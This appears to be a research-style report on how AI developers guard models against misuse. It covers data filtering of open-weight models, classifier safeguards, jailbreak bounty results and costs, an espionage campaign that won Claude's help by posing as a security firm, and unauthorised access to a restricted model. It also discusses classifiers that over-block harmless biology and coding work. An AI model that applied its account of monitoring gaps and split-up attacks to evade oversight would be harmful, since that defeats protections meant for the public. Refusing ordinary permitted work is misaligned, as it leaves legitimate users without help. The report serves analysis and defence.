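A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one the abstract of a biology paper and asked a question about it, the model answered well, and a model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood the last test in the table. The researchers also tried training the model on false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and sometimes improved its scores on the dangerous questions.

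The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That seems right for an amateur. A state weapons programme already has the material, but it also has less need of the model.

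The models in this experiment were small and weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that would happen. Several large developers have said that they filter their data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published what it removed or how it checked the result.

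### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and about halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It could not assume this was enough, because others would be free to train the model further. Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of an attacker and used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as good as they could at biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker would be a group with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

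The model improved considerably at biology, partly because it no longer refused requests and partly because it searched the web better. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test but scored lower on the company's other biology tests. It barely improved at hacking. It solved none of the simulated networks without hints, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles.

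OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" threshold in either field. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that OpenAI's own attempt had not reached that threshold. The second was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

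This is a better test than counting refusals because it measures what a published model can be made to do. In the terms used here, OpenAI estimated *C* after an attacker's improvements and compared it with *S*. Both estimates were probably low. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple agent software, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. They also gave the rival open models no extra training, which made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was. They warn about relying on comparisons with rivals, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open-weight models past a danger threshold without any single release seeming to matter.

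The study also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. But the biology data for gpt-oss had only been halved, and if a fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model that reads half of them will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their word list could catch, including much that was harmless, and removing that much may be necessary.

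### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. One example is the details of how a particular virus spreads, which a model can't easily infer. Filtering has worked badly for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

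Hacking depends much more on skill. Even if a developer removed every published exploit and hacking textbook from the training data, a model that understands how programs work could still notice that a program writes past the end of its memory. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the risk comes mainly from general reasoning and code writing, which filtering doesn't remove. Their position paper has no experiments, but other evidence supports their argument. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's exploits to general progress in coding and reasoning. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, most of its mistakes were ones that would hurt an agent's work in any field, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good idea too soon.

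Developers can still decide how much security training to give a model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for security work, according to Axios, and could have chosen not to. Without that training, the model would probably have been worse at hacking, but Mythos Preview suggests that the ability would have emerged anyway, somewhat later. To remove it completely, a developer would have to make the model worse at reading and debugging code, which is what most customers pay for.

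Removing a dangerous ability would also take it away from security staff. When an attacker got into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help with the defence, and the company used GLM-5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). SaferAI's Henry Papadatos doubts that such cases justify releasing models with dangerous abilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

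Biology may become harder to filter as well, because much of gpt-oss's improvement there came from web search, the gap that the open-book test exposed. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a model adds little by finding something with a search engine, since a person can find it too. That holds for a fact on the first page of results but is less convincing when the useful information is scattered across forty technical papers that a novice couldn't follow without help.

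### What removable safeguards do to casual misuse

A safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop people who aren't experts or aren't trying very hard. Kamachee and colleagues defend such measures as harm reduction, and the history of Stable Diffusion provides some evidence for their view. Stability AI trained the first versions on web images that included a lot of pornography and published them in 2022 with a filter that anyone who downloaded the software could switch off. People soon used them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. For version 2, released that November, the company removed adult images from the training data. It appears to have dropped this policy with the next major version, SDXL, in 2023.

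Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the main site for sharing altered image models, for explicit pictures made with each generation. They found more than 179,000 results for version 1, more than 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for version 2. People could retrain version 2 to make such images, but few did. The site had 186 altered copies of version 2 tagged as explicit, compared with 37,075 of version 1.

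They had little reason to retrain version 2, since version 1 was still free to download. Users also disliked version 2 for other reasons, including its poor pictures of celebrities. The figures show that filtering kept one model from becoming a tool for this kind of abuse, but not that it reduced the total amount. If every capable model had been filtered, somebody would probably have retrained one and shared the result.

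The main weakness of removable safeguards as a barrier to amateurs is that only one person needs the skill to remove them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of language models with their guardrails already removed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Someone who wants one needs only to know that it exists and have a computer that can run it. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mostly affect people who use it unaltered, often through someone else's app or website. This is still a large group, and it includes teenagers who ask on impulse and give up at the first refusal.

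Sites that host altered models can make them harder to find. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in AI images of real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

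## How well do safeguards on hosted models stop misuse?

Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, while someone who uses a hosted model has to get past them. The host can add safeguards around the model, watch for attempts to defeat them, and fix the ones that fail. Misuse remains possible, but it takes more time, skill or money. The safeguards also block some people who mean no harm.

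### From refusals to account bans

Hosts usually combine several safeguards, because one may catch what another misses. The first is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which costs almost nothing to run but is often defeated by jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a large set of machine-written jailbreaks on a Claude model with no other protection, and the model refused only 14% of them.

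Classifiers are the next safeguard. One checks the request before the model answers, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. The developer can retrain a classifier to recognise a new kind of attack without changing the model.

Refusals and classifiers mostly judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss an attack split into many requests that look harmless separately. Hosts therefore also search their records afterwards for patterns across conversations and accounts. In a May 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic listed this monitoring, a team that investigates misuse, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

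Monitoring depends on keeping records. With Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It said it needed the data to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms, and would not use it to train new models. Keeping the data reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company added privacy protections for businesses that September.

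Finally, the host can close a user's account. This stops the user only until they open another, so how well a ban works depends on how hard that is.

### What the classifier tests found

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic based their classifiers on a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. It might allow high-school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translated and reworded the examples, turned some into jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results.

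The classifier that reads answers updates its estimate with every token. If *p*(*t*) is its estimate, after *t* tokens, that the full answer will turn out to be harmful, it stops the model as soon as

*p*(*t*) > *c*,

where *c* is a cut-off that the developer chooses. A lower cut-off stops more harmful answers and more harmless ones.

The researchers first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to make a prototype give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate, and nobody succeeded. One apparent success was due to a software error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, since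 parts that work individually can fail in combination.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version blocked over 95% of the machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without this safeguard. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 95% figure is the share of jailbreak attempts blocked, and an attacker can make many attempts. In this test, 4.4% got through. At that rate, someone who tries 50 different jailbreaks on a question has about a 90% chance that at least one works, assuming each succeeds or fails independently. Finding one jailbreak that works on every question is much harder. Sharma and colleagues focused on these universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

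Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past classifiers guarding eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four people had answers to all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed them.

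A later version did better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some jailbreaks got past the old system because it judged the answer without seeing the request. Their new classifier reads the two together. To save money, they put a much simpler detector in front of it, called a probe, which reads the model's own activations while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

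*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, together they miss 1%, but two copies of the same classifier would still miss 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's judgements overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' did with each other.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial and used 3.5% as much computing as the previous classifiers. However, experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result therefore depends on who is attacking as well as how long they spend.

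### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but AISI has tested systems from several developers. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required had risen steeply for some of them. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known method got harmful biology answers from the earlier model in ten minutes. The later model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

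Those figures come from biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an AISI researcher describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resist attack. It attributes strong safeguards mostly to how much work the developer puts into them.

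The hours experts have needed to jailbreak a model may also be a poor guide to the effort future attacks will take. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who obtains such a tool needs computing time more than expertise.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares developers directly. In July 2026, the FAR.AI team tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert-designed ones were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were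 18 and 231. The team found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finding a universal jailbreak at random cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. In the earlier sum, a poorly guarded rival raises *S*, so a company with excellent safeguards may withhold less than its own tests suggest. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including AISI's automated technique. A score of zero therefore means a model resists common and cheap jailbreaks, but a determined attacker might still find one that works.

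A successful jailbreak doesn't always give the attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of the older classifiers on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. These jailbreaks raised *A* but left it well below *C*. But AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The loss seems to vary widely between jailbreaks, and an attacker can keep looking for one that lowers the model's performance less.

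### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones if misuse is rare enough. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those attempts and 0.05% of harmless requests. It would block about 50 harmless requests for every attempt at misuse it blocked. The misuse rate is invented. The other two figures are similar to Anthropic's results, though those results come from different versions of its system.

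Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, or 53 for every harmful request it stops. In general, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

*f*(1 − *m*) / (*dm*),

where *m* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The answer depends heavily on *m*, which no developer knows exactly.

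| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one, if *f* is 0.05% | The same, if *f* is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 526 | 4,000 |

These ratios may be acceptable if a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed request helps somebody build a weapon, but they make a single alarm very weak evidence against a user. In the middle row, with *f* at 0.05%, fewer than 2% of blocked requests are harmful, so a host that banned people after one alarm would ban dozens of innocent users for each guilty one.

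Repeated alarms are better evidence of misuse than a single alarm. If the alarms are independent, a harmless user who sends 200 requests has less than a one in ten million chance of setting off five or more. But alarms from the same user often aren't independent. A virologist may set off the biology classifier every day, so someone still has to look at what the user is doing.

### An espionage campaign on a hosted model

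*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic's investigators disrupted. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human help.

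Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

The safeguards meant to stop the attack as it happened failed because a request to probe a network looks much the same whether it comes from a security firm or a spy. Monitoring then cut the campaign short.

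Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labelled actors under it, so the company is still finding people who misuse its models. Nobody can calculate what share of misuse it catches, because nobody can count the cases it misses.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic was much more cautious about hacking when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model had the same underlying abilities as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and Fable 5's was much wider than any earlier Claude model's.

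A wide margin means that the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests, and it gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks only slightly expand what a user can obtain, so a person who gets past the classifiers may only get an answer that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. They would need a much more powerful jailbreak to get help with a serious attack.

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and telling the user. At launch, it said fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback. If the share was close to 5% and one session in 100,000 was harmful, the classifiers interrupted about 5,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Few customers would accept that many refusals, but they would more readily accept answers from a slightly weaker model.

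*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Fable 5's classifiers divide hacking requests into four groups. Fable 5 should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data. It should also block high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, including writing exploits and testing a company's defences by breaking in. Anthropic admits that much of this high-risk work is routine for security professionals. The third group, lower-risk work, can include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as ordinary debugging and patching.

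Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of these restrictions. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report prompted a US government order that took the model offline from 12 June until 1 July.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos-class models.

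If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The claim warrants caution because Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The result also depends on how Anthropic asked, because pointing a model at a few lines of faulty code is a much easier test than having it search a large program. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the finding in stronger terms, as information about how to conduct a cyberattack.

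Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop others. The company says government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing has since become less complete. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, the next version of the restricted model, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. AISI's earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its defences.

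The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Within days of the relaunch, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at programming. Customers faced more interruptions because Anthropic had blocked a technique whose reported results, by its own account, weaker models could reproduce.

### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

After the Amazon episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Companies and governments had no common way to tell a minor bypass from an emergency. The scale, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, adds up scores on four criteria.

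| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It helps with many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

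The total gives a rating from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors can raise the rating if the scores seem too low for the danger.

Capability gain depends on what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak. If *A*′ is what a user can access after the jailbreak, the gain in the terms used here is

max(*A*′, *S*) − max(*A*, *S*).

In the earlier invented example, an ordinary customer could find 15 flaws with the restricted model and 40 with a free one. A jailbreak that raises the restricted model's total to 55 adds 15 flaws, because the customer could already find 40 with the free model. Comparing 55 with the restricted model's original 15 would overstate the gain as 40. If a better free model could find 60, the same jailbreak would add nothing.

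A jailbreak's rating can change over time. Mitchell reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been a major gain for an attacker. Today it would count as no gain, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

This approach directs attention to the jailbreaks that matter most. But if assessors count rivals' jailbroken models among the available tools, poor safeguards at one company make jailbreaks at every other company look less serious. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own failure added little, even as the total help available to attackers grew. OpenAI's researchers warned of a similar problem with successive open-weight releases.

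### Biology is harder to separate

AISI has found that safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than those against most other misuse, and it suggests that developers can more easily protect subjects with few harmless uses. Early classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. As models became useful for real research, Anthropic worried about them helping with a much broader range of biological work, where harmful and beneficial requests can look the same.

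Some of the steps in developing medicines could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier given only a request for help with such a step can't easily tell a drug company from a weapons programme, and a skilled attacker can describe weapons work as drug development.

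Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. It argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, and says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities not available anywhere else. If so, *S* is low and a successful biology jailbreak would give an attacker a large capability gain. Preventing that justifies more false alarms than preventing a hacking demonstration that Haiku could also write.

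In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. The company checked that the new version would still "generally" react to harmful and dual-use research, a vaguer assurance than the 99% figure it gave for the Amazon technique.

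Most patients, students and doctors should now see far fewer interruptions, but professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 is unsuitable for drug development. A better classifier may not solve this, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker can send the same request, and telling them apart requires knowing who they are.

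## Can a powerful model be confined to trusted users?

Developers use trusted access schemes to try to find out who a user is. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and the developer relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. This raises *A* for approved users and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. It also spares professionals many false alarms. If nearly everyone in a vetted group who asks for exploit code is a professional tester, a classifier that blocks those requests will block almost nothing but legitimate work.

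A scheme like this can fail in two ways. The wrong people may get in, and people who need the model may not.

### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules of a scheme that the company expanded on 6 October 2026. The scheme has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, and each tier relaxes different safeguards.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
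|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also prove it does this work, for example with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference from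 the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

In the 2025 espionage campaign, attackers got Claude's help by posing as a security firm. Anyone can type that lie into a prompt, but setting up a company convincing enough to be approved as a trusted user takes time and money. A state intelligence service could still do it, and would then face fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer.

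Members also have to protect their access. For the Red Team tier, they must attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, run background checks, and work on devices the organisation controls. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The biology safeguards also stay on. Members can use the models to test their own systems, but they need separate approval to work for clients, and clients may not prompt the models themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation.

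Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can detect violations. Some businesses refuse because their prompts may contain secret code or details of unrepaired flaws. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the company's response, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. According to Anthropic, the records stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible members that already have an exemption can use Claude Mythos 5.2 without data retention, so Anthropic will have less data to search if someone hijacks one of their accounts.

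### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first Mythos model went to a much smaller group of users. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven outside partners would use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco were among them, along with the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan their own code and the open-source code they maintained.

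Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It feared severe damage if people misused such abilities, and planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model first.

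On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements first, and estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). About 200 organisations then had the model, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like it.

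In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough". The two statements are easier to reconcile if precision was what the safeguards had lacked, since Fable 5's classifiers compensated for their uncertainty by blocking a great deal of harmless work. But outsiders could not see what had changed in that week.

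Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that lifts the biology safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Lifting only one set of safeguards limits the damage from a vetting mistake, because an impostor in the biology scheme gets no extra help with hacking.

When Fable 5 launched, an Anthropic employee said there was no clear timeline for a more standardised access scheme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The scheme arrived in October, when Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized Access tier and other security teams could apply for the tiers below. Life scientists now have a separate verification programme. Within six months of the first announcement, an independent researcher with a paid Claude account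 could apply for a newer Mythos model and might get an answer in two days. More of the safeguards would apply to that researcher than to a Glasswing member.

### OpenAI's tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals who want to join must verify their identity and meet account-security requirements, including hardware security keys. Most companies start in a tier called Daybreak Blue. They need separate approval for Daybreak Red, which is for more advanced work, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

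The two Daybreak tiers differ greatly in how often their models respond to requests for advanced security work, such as building exploits or getting around a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests, and the version of the same model in Daybreak Blue responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version in Daybreak Red, responded to 95%.

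Daybreak Blue removes the guardrails that OpenAI puts around the model, so the remaining refusals presumably come from the model's own training. For this kind of work, a defender in the lower tier therefore gets almost nothing that the public lacks. The benefit must come in more routine work, where the guardrails would interrupt harmless tasks that the model itself would not refuse.

OpenAI was more restrictive with its next model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without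 a person guiding each step.

OpenAI still planned to release Astra to the public, but at first only a small group of "alpha testers" would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities. Daybreak Blue members would get them once OpenAI was satisfied with the safeguards. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access scheme. OpenAI would not name them, although Anthropic had named its main partners.

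OpenAI's Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards could also pause or stop legitimate work, sometimes on tasks unrelated to security.

### A Discord group gets in on launch day

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a smaller group of users, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

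The group met in a Discord channel devoted to finding information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. A data breach at Mercor, a company that helps AI developers with training, had revealed details of that format.

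Bloomberg's anonymous source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not used Mythos Preview for hacking. It had tried tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. The source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. The claim that nobody used the model for hacking rests on the word of people with a strong motive to say so. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems or affected its own.

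Monitoring that looks for hacking requests will not detect an intruder who asks for a simple website, as this group did. To catch such intruders, the developer has to check whether each user is authorized, whatever they ask for. The group apparently kept its access for two weeks, while Anthropic's engineers had needed only one night to get a working exploit from the model.

### Each partner adds a way in

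David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He estimates that thousands of people inside the partner organisations had access, and points out that each new member made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of *n* organisations has the same independent chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is

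1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. To bring it back to 40% with 200 organisations, Anthropic would need each one to be a quarter as likely to leak. This helps explain why Anthropic made the June entrants meet security requirements and now limits how many people in an organisation can use the higher tiers.

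The calculation probably understates the problem in one respect, because *n* should also include suppliers, cloud companies and testers. The Discord group got in through a contractor that evaluated models, which a count of Glasswing's partners would have missed. The risks are also not fully independent, since one breached supplier may serve many of the partners.

The Discord group had no copy of Mythos Preview's weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access once it found the intrusion. The damage therefore depends on how long an intruder goes unnoticed and what they do in that time. Lindner said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, though a state would probably try harder than hobbyists did.

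Leaks also weaken the argument for giving defenders a head start. Commey models a policy of giving selected defenders an AI system before the public gets it. In his model, the policy helps only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. The model leaves out leaks from those defenders. Including them would shorten the time defenders could count on, and each additional organisation with access would shorten it further.

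### When the safeguards lock out the defenders

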